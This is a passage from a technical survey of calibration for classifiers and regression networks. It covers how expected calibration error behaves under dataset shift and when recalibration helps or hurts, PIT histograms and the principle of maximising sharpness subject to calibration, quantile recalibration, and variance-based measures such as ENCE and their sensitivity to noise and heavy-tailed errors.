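When accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the original network's ECE improves from 10% to zero, but it makes 50% more errors and both proper scores get worse. The ECE improves only because the network's confidence, which was too low for clean images, happens to be right for images of this difficulty. If accuracy falls further, to 60%, the network is overconfident and its ECE returns to 10%.

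The confidence of real networks usually falls on corrupted images, but by less than their accuracy. Hekler and colleagues give the same explanation, yet they also describe the falling ECE as improved robustness. A better measure of robustness is how much the gap between confidence and accuracy changes, whatever its starting point. If the errors mostly have the same sign, the recent networks' gaps changed by at least 2.2 to 3.7 points on ImageNet-V2, which is within the range for the older networks. The evidence for robustness is stronger on severely altered images, where reliability diagrams show that confidence and accuracy moved apart less in the recent networks than in the older ones.

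### Where the underconfidence comes from

Minderer and colleagues had already tested label smoothing as one cause, by training an EfficientNet with different amounts of it. Without temperature scaling, the networks trained with smoothing had the lowest ECE, and the best amount of smoothing depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling on clean images, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. Smoothing had only lowered confidence, by an amount that suits a particular severity. Temperature scaling also removed the unusual behaviour of EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. Its ECE then rose with severity, as it did for the other families.

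Hekler and colleagues did not isolate why the newer networks behave differently, but one of their experiments suggests that training is the cause. When they fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, ECE rose along with the error, as it does for older networks. They suspect that extensive pretraining on images similar to ImageNet's explains the difference. Convolutional networks were also better calibrated than transformers on all four of their medical datasets, so the advantage of vision transformers on ImageNet does not seem to hold for images in general.

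### When recalibration makes things worse

On clean images, temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6% and the older vision transformer's from 3.8% to 2.1%. Under severe corruption, however, it raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 percentage points at severity 4 and by 3.4 points at severity 5. The more flexible recalibration methods that Hekler and colleagues tried also raised EVA's ECE at these severities. Recalibration lowered ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-V2 but raised it on ImageNet-A.

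In the made-up network, recalibration raises confidence from 70% to 80%. If accuracy falls to 75%, both versions are off by five points, and if it falls further, the original has the lower ECE. Recalibrating an underconfident network therefore reduces ECE only if accuracy falls, relative to confidence, by less than half the original underconfidence. For ConvNeXt, half is about 4.7 points. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that every calibration error has the same sign and that corruption lowers the confidence of both versions equally.

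An overconfident network doesn't have this problem, because recalibration lowers its confidence, and when accuracy falls, its confidence should be lower still. This fits the results for the ResNet-50 and the older vision transformer, where recalibration still helped on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A.

Ovadia and colleagues had found a similar failure in a model that predicts whether people will click on an advertisement. They simulated a shift by replacing some input categories with random ones. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3% and the median NLL from 0.788 to 0.829. We would expect this if the model was slightly underconfident on the original data.

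### Recalibration for natural shifts

Corrupted photographs may be a poor guide to the shifts that occur in practice. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore used natural shifts. They trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks and tested them on images such as mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides with different staining and wildlife photographs from new locations.

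For single networks, the most effective change was adding unrelated images to the held-out data used for recalibration. These were photographs of textures, which contain none of the tasks' classes. About one texture for every ten ordinary images was a good compromise. Adding the textures improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, as measured by both ECE and the Brier score. Ordinary temperature scaling then did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifts, and the differences between recalibration methods were no longer significant.

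On several tasks, however, ECE on unshifted images got worse. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so the textures can help only by changing the temperature for all images, presumably by raising it. A higher temperature leaves the network underconfident on familiar images but better calibrated on harder ones, much like the recent ImageNet networks before recalibration.

Lowering confidence during training had a similar effect. Without recalibration, networks trained with both label smoothing and a penalty on confident predictions had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. After recalibration, no special training loss was consistently better than the standard one.

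Roschewitz and colleagues also fine-tuned foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. These classifiers were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both shifted and unshifted images and with every recalibration method the team used. Based on a further experiment, they attributed the improvement to the pretraining rather than the size of the networks. The textures still helped these classifiers, so recalibration remains useful after pretraining.

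Averaging three networks also improved calibration under shift. Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted images than scaling the average, but a higher ECE on unshifted images in five of the eight tasks. Adding textures often worsened the ensembles' calibration, probably because averaging already lowers confidence where the networks disagree, and lowering it further makes the ensembles underconfident.

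### Different winners on ECE and NLL

*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, November 2026) proposed a method that changes confidence separately for each image. It measures how far the network's internal representation of an image is from those of the training images. The greater the distance, the more it replaces the network's logits with a fallback distribution, by default based on the network's average outputs. It uses only clean held-out images to learn how quickly this replacement should increase with distance.

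The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-152 on clean ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-C at its highest severity. Density-aware calibration also adjusts confidence according to how unusual an image is, but does so by changing the temperature.

| Method | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | NLL, clean | NLL, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 4.0% | 0.87 | 3.49 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.5% | 18.3% | 0.73 | 3.61 |
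| Density-aware calibration | 3.6% | 13.2% | 0.73 | 3.51 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.9% | 18.9% | 0.97 | 10.84 |
| TrustMix | 1.7% | 6.9% | 0.68 | 3.67 |

The unadjusted network's ECE falls by more than two thirds while its NLL quadruples. These figures fit the explanation above. If 13.2 points of underconfidence become 4.0 points of overconfidence, accuracy has fallen by 17.2 points more than confidence. The recalibrated network, which starts near zero, should then end up overconfident by about that much, and its ECE is 18.3%. ResNet-152 is underconfident even though its design is older than ConvNeXt's, which is further evidence that underconfidence depends on how a network is trained.

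On the corrupted images, the recalibration methods rank differently by ECE than by NLL. TrustMix has about half the ECE of density-aware calibration, but its NLL is worse than that of density-aware calibration and slightly worse than that of temperature scaling. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that their method's advantage under shift is more consistent for ECE than for NLL. A user who needs the confidence to match the share of correct predictions has reason to prefer TrustMix here. Someone who uses the probabilities of all 1,000 classes may do better with density-aware calibration, which gives the true class a higher average probability (geometric mean).

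NLL is also useful for deciding whether to recalibrate. Temperature scaling lowers this network's NLL by 0.14 on clean images and raises it by 0.12 on severely corrupted ones, so it lowers the average NLL unless more than about 54% of the images are this badly corrupted. ECE can't be averaged in this way, because errors on clean and corrupted images can cancel in the same bin.

### What held-out data can guarantee

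If future images come from the same source as the held-out ones, the held-out results are a valid estimate of future performance, apart from chance variation. They can show how well calibrated a classifier is and whether recalibration helps, as long as the evaluation images were not used for fitting.

This guarantee doesn't extend to other kinds of image. Suppose two classifiers give identical predictions on every clear photograph, but in fog one is calibrated and the other is almost always wrong while reporting 99% confidence. Testing them on a held-out set of clear photographs won't reveal the difference, however large the set is. Adding textures or artificial corruptions to the set helps only to the extent that they resemble the change that actually occurs.

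Even a change in the proportions of familiar images can make a classifier miscalibrated. Suppose a classifier's confidence is always 80%, and it is right on 90% of daytime photographs and 70% of night-time ones. With equal numbers of each, it is calibrated. If the share of night-time photographs rises to 80%, its accuracy falls to 74% and it is overconfident by six percentage points. Checking calibration separately for day and night would reveal this risk in advance. A classifier that is calibrated within each group stays calibrated when only the proportions change.

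Unlabelled images from the new conditions show whether average confidence has changed, but not whether accuracy has. A fairly small labelled sample is enough to estimate accuracy. With 400 images and an accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so an average confidence of 80% would be clearly too high. Comparing average confidence with accuracy is most sensitive when confidence is too high or too low at nearly every confidence level, as in most of these studies.

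## Simulated forecasters of a continuous quantity: coverage, the probability integral transform and sharpness

The forecasts so far were for events that either happen or don't. A forecast of a continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, gives every exact value a probability of zero, so we have to check its calibration on ranges of values. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. A central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile of the predictive distribution to the 95% quantile, which leaves a 5% predicted chance that the outcome falls below the interval and a 5% chance that it falls above. If the forecasts are correct, 90% of the outcomes fall inside their intervals in the long run.

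Coverage at one level can look right by accident. If a forecaster's 90% intervals are all a little too high, 10% of the outcomes may fall below them and almost none above. The probability integral transform (PIT) checks all levels at once.

### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome is the forecast probability of a value at or below that outcome. If the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2 degrees, an actual temperature of 22 degrees has a PIT of 0.84 and one of 16 degrees has a PIT of 0.02.

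If the forecast is correct, the PIT is at most p with probability p, because this happens exactly when the outcome is at most the forecast's p-quantile. The PIT is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the forecast, so we can put days with very different forecasts into one histogram, which should be flat apart from chance. With 1,000 independent outcomes and 20 bins, each bin should hold about 50 outcomes, with a standard deviation of 7. The fraction of outcomes in the 18 central bins is the coverage of the central 90% intervals.

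Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, trace the transform back to Karl Pearson in 1933. They study it in a simulation where nature draws a mean μ each day from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then draws the outcome from N(μ, 1). A forecaster who knows μ should state N(μ, 1). Simple mistakes change the histogram in recognisable ways:

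| Forecast | Shape | Lowest of 20 bins | Bin just below the middle | Highest bin | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | flat | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Standard deviation 0.5 instead of 1 | U | 20.5% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 59% |
| Standard deviation 2 instead of 1 | hump | 0.05% | 9.9% | 0.05% | 99.9% |
| Mean too high by 0.5 | falling slope | 12.6% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 86% |

If the forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes fall in their tails, which overfills the outer bins. If the forecasts are too high, most outcomes fall in their lower half.

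A U shape can have another cause, as Hamill warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001). Suppose the forecaster states the correct spread, but the mean is 1 too high on half of the days and 1 too low on the others. The outer bins then hold 13% each and the middle ones 3%. Separate histograms for the two kinds of day would slope in opposite directions, revealing the biases in the mean.

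Hamill's title refers to a version of the histogram for ensembles, which are sets of simulations that weather services run from slightly different starting conditions. This histogram shows how often the outcome ranks first, second and so on among the members. If the outcome behaves like one more member, all ranks are equally common. With nine members, the outcome then falls outside their range one time in five, so the range is an 80% interval.

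### Four forecasters with flat histograms

A flat histogram does not prove that the forecasts are correct. Gneiting and colleagues compared four forecasters over 10,000 simulated days:

- The ideal forecaster knows μ and states N(μ, 1).
- The climatological forecaster always states N(0, 2), the overall distribution of the outcomes.
- The unfocused forecaster states an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and a second normal distribution, which a coin toss places 1 higher or 1 lower.
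- Hamill's forecaster hands the task to one of three students at random. One student's mean is 0.5 too high, another's is 0.5 too low, and the third has the right mean but a variance of 1.69.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |
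| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |

All four histograms look flat, and for the first three forecasters the true PIT distribution is exactly uniform. The unfocused forecaster's is uniform because its errors cancel. On days when the second distribution is higher, the stated p-quantile is μ + x, where ½Φ(x) + ½Φ(x − 1) = p and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1). The outcome is below that quantile with probability Φ(x). When the second distribution is lower, the whole forecast moves down by 1 and the probability is Φ(x − 1). The average of the two probabilities is p.

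The cancellation is only approximate for Hamill's forecaster. The two biased students' 90% intervals cover 86% of outcomes, and the third student's cover 97%. The combined PIT distribution differs from uniform by at most 0.0032, less than the chance variation in 10,000 outcomes.

The ideal forecaster has the lowest NLL. The expected NLL is ½ ln(2πe) = 1.42 for the ideal forecaster and ½ ln(4πe) = 1.77 for the climatological one, and the simulated scores are within 0.02 of these values. The continuous ranked probability score, explained in a later section, gives the same order.

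### Maximising sharpness subject to calibration

The flat histograms do not measure sharpness. One can measure it by the average width of the prediction intervals or the average predicted variance. Gneiting and colleagues also recommend box plots of the widths, because an average does not show how much the widths vary from day to day.

As with events, judging forecasts by sharpness alone rewards false certainty. The forecaster who knows μ but states a standard deviation of 0.5 has 90% intervals 1.64 wide, half the width of the ideal forecaster's. However, this forecaster's expected NLL is 2.23, much worse than the climatological forecaster's. Gneiting and colleagues therefore base their method on the first section's rule of maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

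They applied this principle to 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the border between Oregon and Washington. The persistence method adds each of its 19 most recent errors to the latest wind speed. The autoregressive method is a standard time series model. The regime-switching method also uses measurements from two other sites and fits a separate model for each weather pattern.

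| Method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Width of 50% intervals (m/s) | Width of 90% intervals (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 89.2% | 2.63 | 7.51 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 90.4% | 2.74 | 6.55 |
| Regime-switching | 51.2% | 88.4% | 2.20 | 5.31 |

The autoregressive forecasts have almost perfect coverage at 90%, but their 50% intervals are too wide and their PIT histogram is hump-shaped. Their PIT values are also correlated at lags of up to five hours, which suggests that the wind alternates between steady and changeable periods that the model does not account for. Persistence gives narrower intervals than the autoregressive method at 50% and wider ones at 90%, so which method is sharper depends on the interval level.

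The regime-switching method is the sharpest at both levels. Its 90% intervals cover slightly too few outcomes, but if the errors are roughly normal, widening them by 5% would correct the coverage and still leave them 15% narrower than the autoregressive method's.

### Does the principle always favour the best forecaster?

Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that the sharpest calibrated forecaster is the ideal one, but they also showed that a flat PIT histogram is too weak a form of calibration for the conjecture to hold. In a numerical version of their counterexample, the outcome is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 on noisy days and 0.25 on quiet days, which are equally common. On noisy days a forecaster states an equal mixture of zero-mean normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. On quiet days it halves both standard deviations. The PIT values are exactly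 uniform, and the average predicted variance is 0.39, compared with 0.53 for the ideal forecaster. The forecaster seems calibrated and sharper than the ideal one, but its 90% intervals cover 81% of outcomes on noisy days and 99% on quiet days.

Tsyplakov (2011) proved in *Evaluating density forecasts* that the conjecture is true for a stronger form of calibration. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, across all the days when it gives the same predictive distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. For classifiers, this is the full-vector calibration of the earlier section on three classes. On the days when an auto-calibrated forecaster gives a particular distribution, its expected NLL equals the entropy of that distribution. Over all days, its expected NLL therefore equals its average entropy, a measure of sharpness. The ideal forecaster has the lowest expected NLL of all forecasters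 with the same information, so it is the sharpest of those that are auto-calibrated.

The same argument works for the average variance, but not for the average width of intervals. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 on 95% of days and 10 on the other 5%. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals are 4.77 wide on average, while the climatological forecaster's are 3.75 wide, because a 90% interval can leave out most of the extreme outcomes. Both forecasters are auto-calibrated, so choosing the one with the narrower intervals would be a mistake.

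Tsyplakov considers the principle useful for understanding forecasts but hard to apply, since real forecasts are rarely auto-calibrated and a proper score already accounts for both calibration and sharpness. He gives the example of a series in which each value depends on the previous one through a scrambled function. The usual PIT tests accept the constant forecast N(0, 1), although a forecaster who knew the function could do much better. A proper score would show the difference. The example supports the first section's advice to choose between models by proper scores. PIT histograms are more useful for finding out what is wrong with a model.

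### Calibration within groups and for similar forecasts

Checking coverage separately on noisy and quiet days revealed the flaw in the sharper-than-ideal forecaster. Grouping the days by coin toss does the same for the unfocused forecaster, if someone has recorded the tosses. The outcome is below the stated median on 69% of the days when the second distribution is higher, and on 31% of the others.

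We can also group the cases by the forecasts themselves. The unfocused forecast looks the same whether its extra distribution is above or below μ, so we can't recover the coin toss from it. For example, a mean forecast of 1.5 comes from either μ = 1 or μ = 2, but μ = 1 is about 4.5 times as likely because μ is usually close to zero. The average outcome after this forecast is therefore 1.18. High forecasts are too high and low ones too low, and these errors cancel in the PIT histogram.

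Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, turn this into a general method. They choose one feature of the predictive distribution, such as its mean, its 90% quantile or the probability of staying below some threshold, and compare it with the same feature of the outcomes among cases with the same forecast value. This gives a reliability diagram for that feature. To estimate it from data, they extend the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. For a quantile, the extended algorithm pools neighbouring cases and takes the quantile of their outcomes instead of the average.

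The mean squared error also splits into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. The unfocused forecaster's mean has an expected squared error of 1.25, compared with 1 for the ideal forecaster and 2 for the climatological one. Recalibrating that mean based on its value alone would remove only about 0.05 of the 0.25 excess over the ideal forecaster. The other 0.20 would remain because the coin toss hides information about μ that recalibration can't restore.

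One might hope that two easy checks would replace these diagrams. Marginal calibration requires the average of all the predictive distributions to match the overall distribution of the outcomes. It exposes the unfocused forecaster, whose average forecast has a variance of 2.5 instead of 2. On its own it is very weak, because a forecaster who states N(−μ, 1) and so gets the sign wrong every day also passes. Gneiting and Resin show that even passing both checks isn't enough. Their example has three equally common forecasts for a quantity that can be low, medium or high, with values spread evenly within each range:

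| Forecast (low, medium, high) | True probabilities |
|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 |

The PIT is uniform, and forecasts and outcomes both average one third for each range, but every forecast is wrong.

Resin and colleagues describe auto-calibration for continuous quantities as very difficult, if not impossible, to check, because a model rarely states the same distribution twice. Reliability diagrams for several quantiles and thresholds are a practical compromise. They take more work than a PIT histogram and can still miss errors, but they would catch every miscalibrated forecaster in this section whose errors appear at those quantiles or thresholds.

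### Quantile calibration of neural networks

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, applied these ideas to neural networks. They call a model calibrated if, for every p, a fraction p of the outcomes falls below the stated p-quantile. For continuous forecasts, this is equivalent to a uniform PIT. Later papers call this property quantile calibration, which is confusing because Gneiting and Resin use that name for a stronger requirement, that the fraction also be p among cases with the same stated p-quantile.

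Their calibration plot shows the observed share p̂ⱼ of outcomes below the stated pⱼ-quantile for several levels p₁, …, pₘ. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The calibration error is

Σ wⱼ(pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²,

and they set all the weights wⱼ to 1. This is a sum, so it depends on the number of levels. For the forecaster who states half the true standard deviation, it is 0.11 with levels at every 10% and 0.25 with levels at every 5%.

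To recalibrate a model, they use its PIT values:

1. Calculate the PIT of every outcome in a recalibration set.
2. For each of these values p, find the share of all the PIT values that are at most p.
3. Fit a rising function R to these shares, for example by isotonic regression.
4. Replace each new predictive distribution F(y) with R(F(y)).

If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the stated 95% quantile, the method relabels it as the 80% quantile. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) proves that this makes the PIT uniform if R, the function that maps stated probabilities to true ones, is known exactly. The new PIT is at most u when the old one is at most R⁻¹(u), and this has probability u by the definition of R.

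Recalibration turns the simulated forecaster with half the true standard deviation into the ideal one. It leaves the climatological and unfocused forecasters unchanged because their PIT values are already uniform. It flattens the histogram of the forecaster whose mean is 1 too high or 1 too low, but only by doubling the predicted variance. Its expected NLL falls from 1.92 to 1.76, which is barely better than that of a forecaster that ignores μ.

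### What recalibration achieved on real data

Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight small datasets, reserving a quarter of each for testing. For a neural network that estimates its uncertainty by dropout, recalibration reduced the calibration error on every dataset, and the average fell from 0.12 to 0.03. For Bayesian linear regression, the average fell from 0.077 to 0.036, but the error rose slightly on two datasets. The recalibrated network also had a lower calibration error than two other uncertainty methods, concrete dropout and ensembles, on all eight datasets, although those methods had no recalibration step.

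Some of the remaining error is probably noise. The smallest dataset has 194 cases, which leaves about 48 for testing. With levels at every 10%, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average error of 0.034 on so few cases. Averaging over five random splits, as Kuleshov and colleagues did, doesn't remove this error, because squared errors cannot cancel. The small increases for linear regression (0.053 to 0.057 and 0.073 to 0.083) may therefore be noise.

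They also fitted R on the training data, against their own advice to use separate data, and reported no significant overfitting. Reusing the training data is risky for a network that fits it much more closely than new data, because R would then make the intervals too narrow. In a larger test, which involved estimating the distance of objects in photographs, applying R reduced the error from 0.055 to 0.024.

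Kuleshov and colleagues' results table gives accuracy and calibration error but neither sharpness nor a proper score, so it doesn't show whether the predictive distributions improved overall. They acknowledge that recalibration can make forecasts less sharp if the original intervals were too narrow. A simulated shop that ordered perishable goods according to predicted demand provides some evidence that the forecasts are useful. It earned $61,690 with the recalibrated model, against $60,894 with an ensemble and $60,082 with concrete dropout. However, the comparison doesn't include the same model without recalibration.

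Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, compared recalibrating networks after training to penalizing miscalibration during training. Recalibration gave the best calibration, while the penalties gave a good compromise between calibration and sharpness. They also showed that quantile recalibration is a special case of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use errors on held-out data to set intervals with guaranteed coverage even for small samples.

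That guarantee is for average coverage over all cases. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) makes the same criticism of quantile calibration, which a model can achieve while predicting the true distributions very poorly. *Distribution Calibration for Regression* (2019) proves that auto-calibration, which it calls distribution calibration, implies quantile calibration but not the reverse. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2022) pursues this stronger property with a recalibration function that can treat different predictive distributions differently. A single function R can't do that, so if a network's intervals are too narrow for one kind of input and too wide for another, R changes both in the same direction.

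## Networks that predict their own variance: comparing predicted and actual error

For each input, a regression network that outputs a mean and a variance predicts the outcome with the mean and the squared error with the variance. A self-driving car can use these variances to track a pedestrian, combining position estimates from successive camera images and giving less weight to those with a high variance. This weighting helps only if the estimates with high variances tend to have larger errors, which coverage averaged over all inputs does not test.

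### Random variances that pass a coverage check

Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, object that recalibration can make almost any variances pass a quantile calibration test. Suppose the errors are normal and always have a standard deviation of 1, but a network predicts 1 or 3 at random with equal probability. Quantile recalibration applies the same correction to every forecast. The new 90% intervals extend 1.28 predicted standard deviations on either side of the mean. They cover 80% of the outcomes when the network predicted 1 and almost 100% when it predicted 3, so the average is 90%. Average coverage is also right at every other level, even though the predicted standard deviations are random.

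The problem can also arise without recalibration. In an example by Levi and colleagues, the outcome y follows N(0, 1), and the network draws an independent number z from the same distribution and predicts a Cauchy distribution with centre 0 and scale |z|. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables has a Cauchy distribution with centre 0 and scale 1, and so does y/|z|. The forecasts are therefore perfectly quantile-calibrated, but their widths are unrelated to the errors.

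Levi and colleagues also simulated data with true standard deviations from 0.1 to 1, and replaced the predicted standard deviations with random numbers between 1 and 10. After recalibration on 6,000 cases, observed and expected coverage matched almost perfectly.

### Sorting the cases by predicted variance

Their alternative is variance calibration. Among all cases with the same predicted variance σ², the mean squared error should equal σ²:

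E[(y − μ)² | σ²] = σ²,

where μ is the predicted mean. A network rarely predicts exactly the same variance twice, so they group similar variances and calculate the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE):

1. Sort the cases by predicted variance and divide them into N bins of equal size.
2. In each bin, take the square root of the average predicted variance (RMV) and the square root of the average squared error (RMSE).
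3. Divide the absolute difference between the two by the RMV.
4. Average the results over the bins.

As a formula,

ENCE = (1/N) Σ |RMVⱼ − RMSEⱼ| / RMVⱼ.

Here is a made-up network with three bins:

| Predicted variance | RMV | RMSE | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0 | 1.3 | 30% |
| Medium | 2.0 | 2.2 | 10% |
| High | 4.0 | 3.2 | 20% |

The ENCE is 20%. The network is overconfident in the first two bins and underconfident in the third.

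Tests that average over all cases can even give opposite results about whether the predicted variances are too high or too low. The mean predicted variance is 7 and the mean squared error is 5.59, so the variances look too high. The other common test divides each squared error by its predicted variance and averages the ratios. This average, the mean squared z-score, should be 1. If the variances within each bin are equal, it is 1.18, so the variances look too low. The results differ because the first test depends mostly on the cases with high variances, while the second weights all cases equally.

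ENCE is higher for overconfidence than for underconfidence by the same factor. It is 100% when the predicted standard deviations are half as large as they should be, but 50% when they are twice as large. A related measure, the uncertainty calibration error (UCE), averages the absolute differences between mean squared error and mean variance without normalizing them. In the table these differences are 0.69, 0.84 and 5.76, so the third bin accounts for 79% of the total.

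Levi and colleagues recalibrate a network by multiplying all its standard deviations by the factor that minimizes NLL on held-out data. For normal forecasts, the square of this factor is the mean squared z-score. In the example, the factor is 1.09. Applying it lowers ENCE only to 15.8%, because it also raises the variances in the third bin.

A single factor worked better for an object detector that draws boxes around cars and people in road photographs. The detector was overconfident about the position, width and height of the boxes in every bin. Factors between 1.1 and 1.2 cut ENCE from 13–25% to 5–8%. Quantile recalibration gave 4–13%, with better results for the two position coordinates and worse results for width and height. The objection Levi and colleagues raise therefore applies to using quantile calibration as a test, since quantile recalibration works well enough as a repair if the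 original variances already rise and fall with the errors.

### A constant variance with an ENCE of zero

Suppose a network predicts the correct mean for every input. Its errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for half of the inputs and 3 for the other half, but it predicts a variance of 5 for all of them. The mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, which matches the average predicted variance. Because every input has the same predicted variance, the network is also variance-calibrated, and its expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) is zero apart from sampling error.

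| | Error standard deviation 1 | Error standard deviation 3 | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 87% | 38% | 63% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | almost 100% | 86% | 93% |
| NLL, variance 5 for all | 1.82 | 2.62 | 2.22 |
| NLL, correct variances | 1.42 | 2.52 | 1.97 |

The intervals are much too wide for one half and too narrow for the other. The correct variances have a better NLL, but ENCE is zero for both.

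This network's 50% intervals also have the wrong coverage, so it fails the quantile calibration test that the random variances passed. Küppers, Schneider and Haselhoff (2022), in *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection*, note that variance calibration implies quantile calibration if the predicted means are correct and the outcomes are normally distributed around them. This requires the errors to be normal among all cases with the same predicted variance, but in the example they are a mixture of two normal distributions.

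Levi and colleagues recognise that a constant variance can have an ENCE of zero, so they recommend also reporting the coefficient of variation of the predicted standard deviations (their standard deviation divided by their mean). This coefficient is 0 for the constant variance and 0.5 for the correct standard deviations. However, it would also be 0.5 if the network swapped its predictions for the two halves, and 0 would be the right value if all the errors had the same spread.

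Binning the cases by an input feature is a more direct check. With the two halves as bins, the relative gaps are 55% and 34%, and ENCE is 45%. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, suggest grouping medical sensor data by signal quality, for example. This only helps if the chosen feature is related to the size of the errors. (The same 45% can appear by accident. If software leaves cases with equal variances in their original order, and the file lists one half before the other, two bins will separate the halves.)

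### How much of an ENCE is noise

Even a perfectly calibrated network has an ENCE above zero. In a bin of k normal errors with standard deviation σ, the RMSE varies around σ with a standard deviation of about σ/√(2k). The average absolute gap is about 0.8 times as large, so with M cases and N bins the expected ENCE is approximately

1/√(πk) = √(N/(πM)).

For 5,000 cases and 36 bins, this gives 4.8%. *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023) found about 5% in simulations and showed that ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins when a network is calibrated or nearly calibrated. If the standard deviations are clearly too high or too low everywhere, ENCE depends much less on the number of bins, because nearly all the gaps have the same sign.

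Comparisons between networks should therefore use the same bins. For a single network, Pernot calculates ENCE with many values of N, the number of bins, and fits a straight line to ENCE against √N. The line's intercept estimates the calibration error without the noise, and should be close to zero for a calibrated network.

He tried this on the predictions from *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (Busk, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2021), which had reported an ENCE of about 5% for the energies of 13,885 molecules. With 15 bins, a calibrated network with normal errors would get about 1.9%. The line started at 1.9% with a standard error of 0.3, so there was some miscalibration, but less than the reported 5% suggested. For two sets of materials data, the lines started at 6% and 7%. The standard errors may be too small, because every point on a line is computed from the same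 cases.

Another way to find the noise level is to draw artificial errors with the predicted variances, calculate ENCE, and repeat thousands of times. This requires choosing a shape for the error distribution. Student's t-distribution with six degrees of freedom has heavier tails than a normal distribution with the same variance, and makes the noise in ENCE roughly one and a half times as large. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, recommends trying both distributions and not using a measure for validation if the results differ by more than simulation error. He concludes that ENCE is too sensitive to this choice when the shape is unknown.

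### A few very large errors

Heavy tails also make it unreliable to compare mean squared error with mean predicted variance. Suppose that one of 1,000 cases has a standard deviation of 100, the rest have a standard deviation of 1, and the network predicts every standard deviation correctly. That one case contributes 91% of the mean predicted variance. Its squared error will be below its variance about two times in three, and the network will then usually look underconfident. The mean squared z-score avoids this problem because it divides each squared error by the predicted variance for that case.

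Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, found that heavy tails were common in nine sets of predictions of chemical and physical properties. For two of the sets, the distribution fitted to the squared errors has an infinite mean, although the fit was poor for one of them. In simulations of calibrated networks with 5,000 cases each, heavy tails biased the comparison of RMV and RMSE towards underconfidence. The mean squared z-score was accurate except with the heaviest-tailed errors.

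Sorting by predicted variance helps because the variances within each bin are then mostly similar. But the last bin can still cover a wide range, and a few errors can dominate it. In the molecular data, several very large errors inflated ENCE when there were few bins. Pernot therefore proposes replacing the relative gap in each bin with the absolute logarithm of the mean squared z-score. The logarithm also treats variances that are half or twice the right size as equally wrong. This version should work better with heavy-tailed variances, but it is just as sensitive to heavy-tailed errors and still depends on the number of bins.

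Variance may sometimes be the wrong quantity to predict. Küppers and colleagues found that a Cauchy distribution fitted an object detector's errors much better than a normal distribution did. A Cauchy distribution has no finite variance, so if the errors followed one, no predicted variance could be correct, but intervals and quantiles would still be well defined.

### Thirteen measures on 26 datasets

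Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, compared 13 measures on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets. They trained an ensemble of five small networks on each dataset, ranked the datasets by each measure and calculated the correlations between the rankings.

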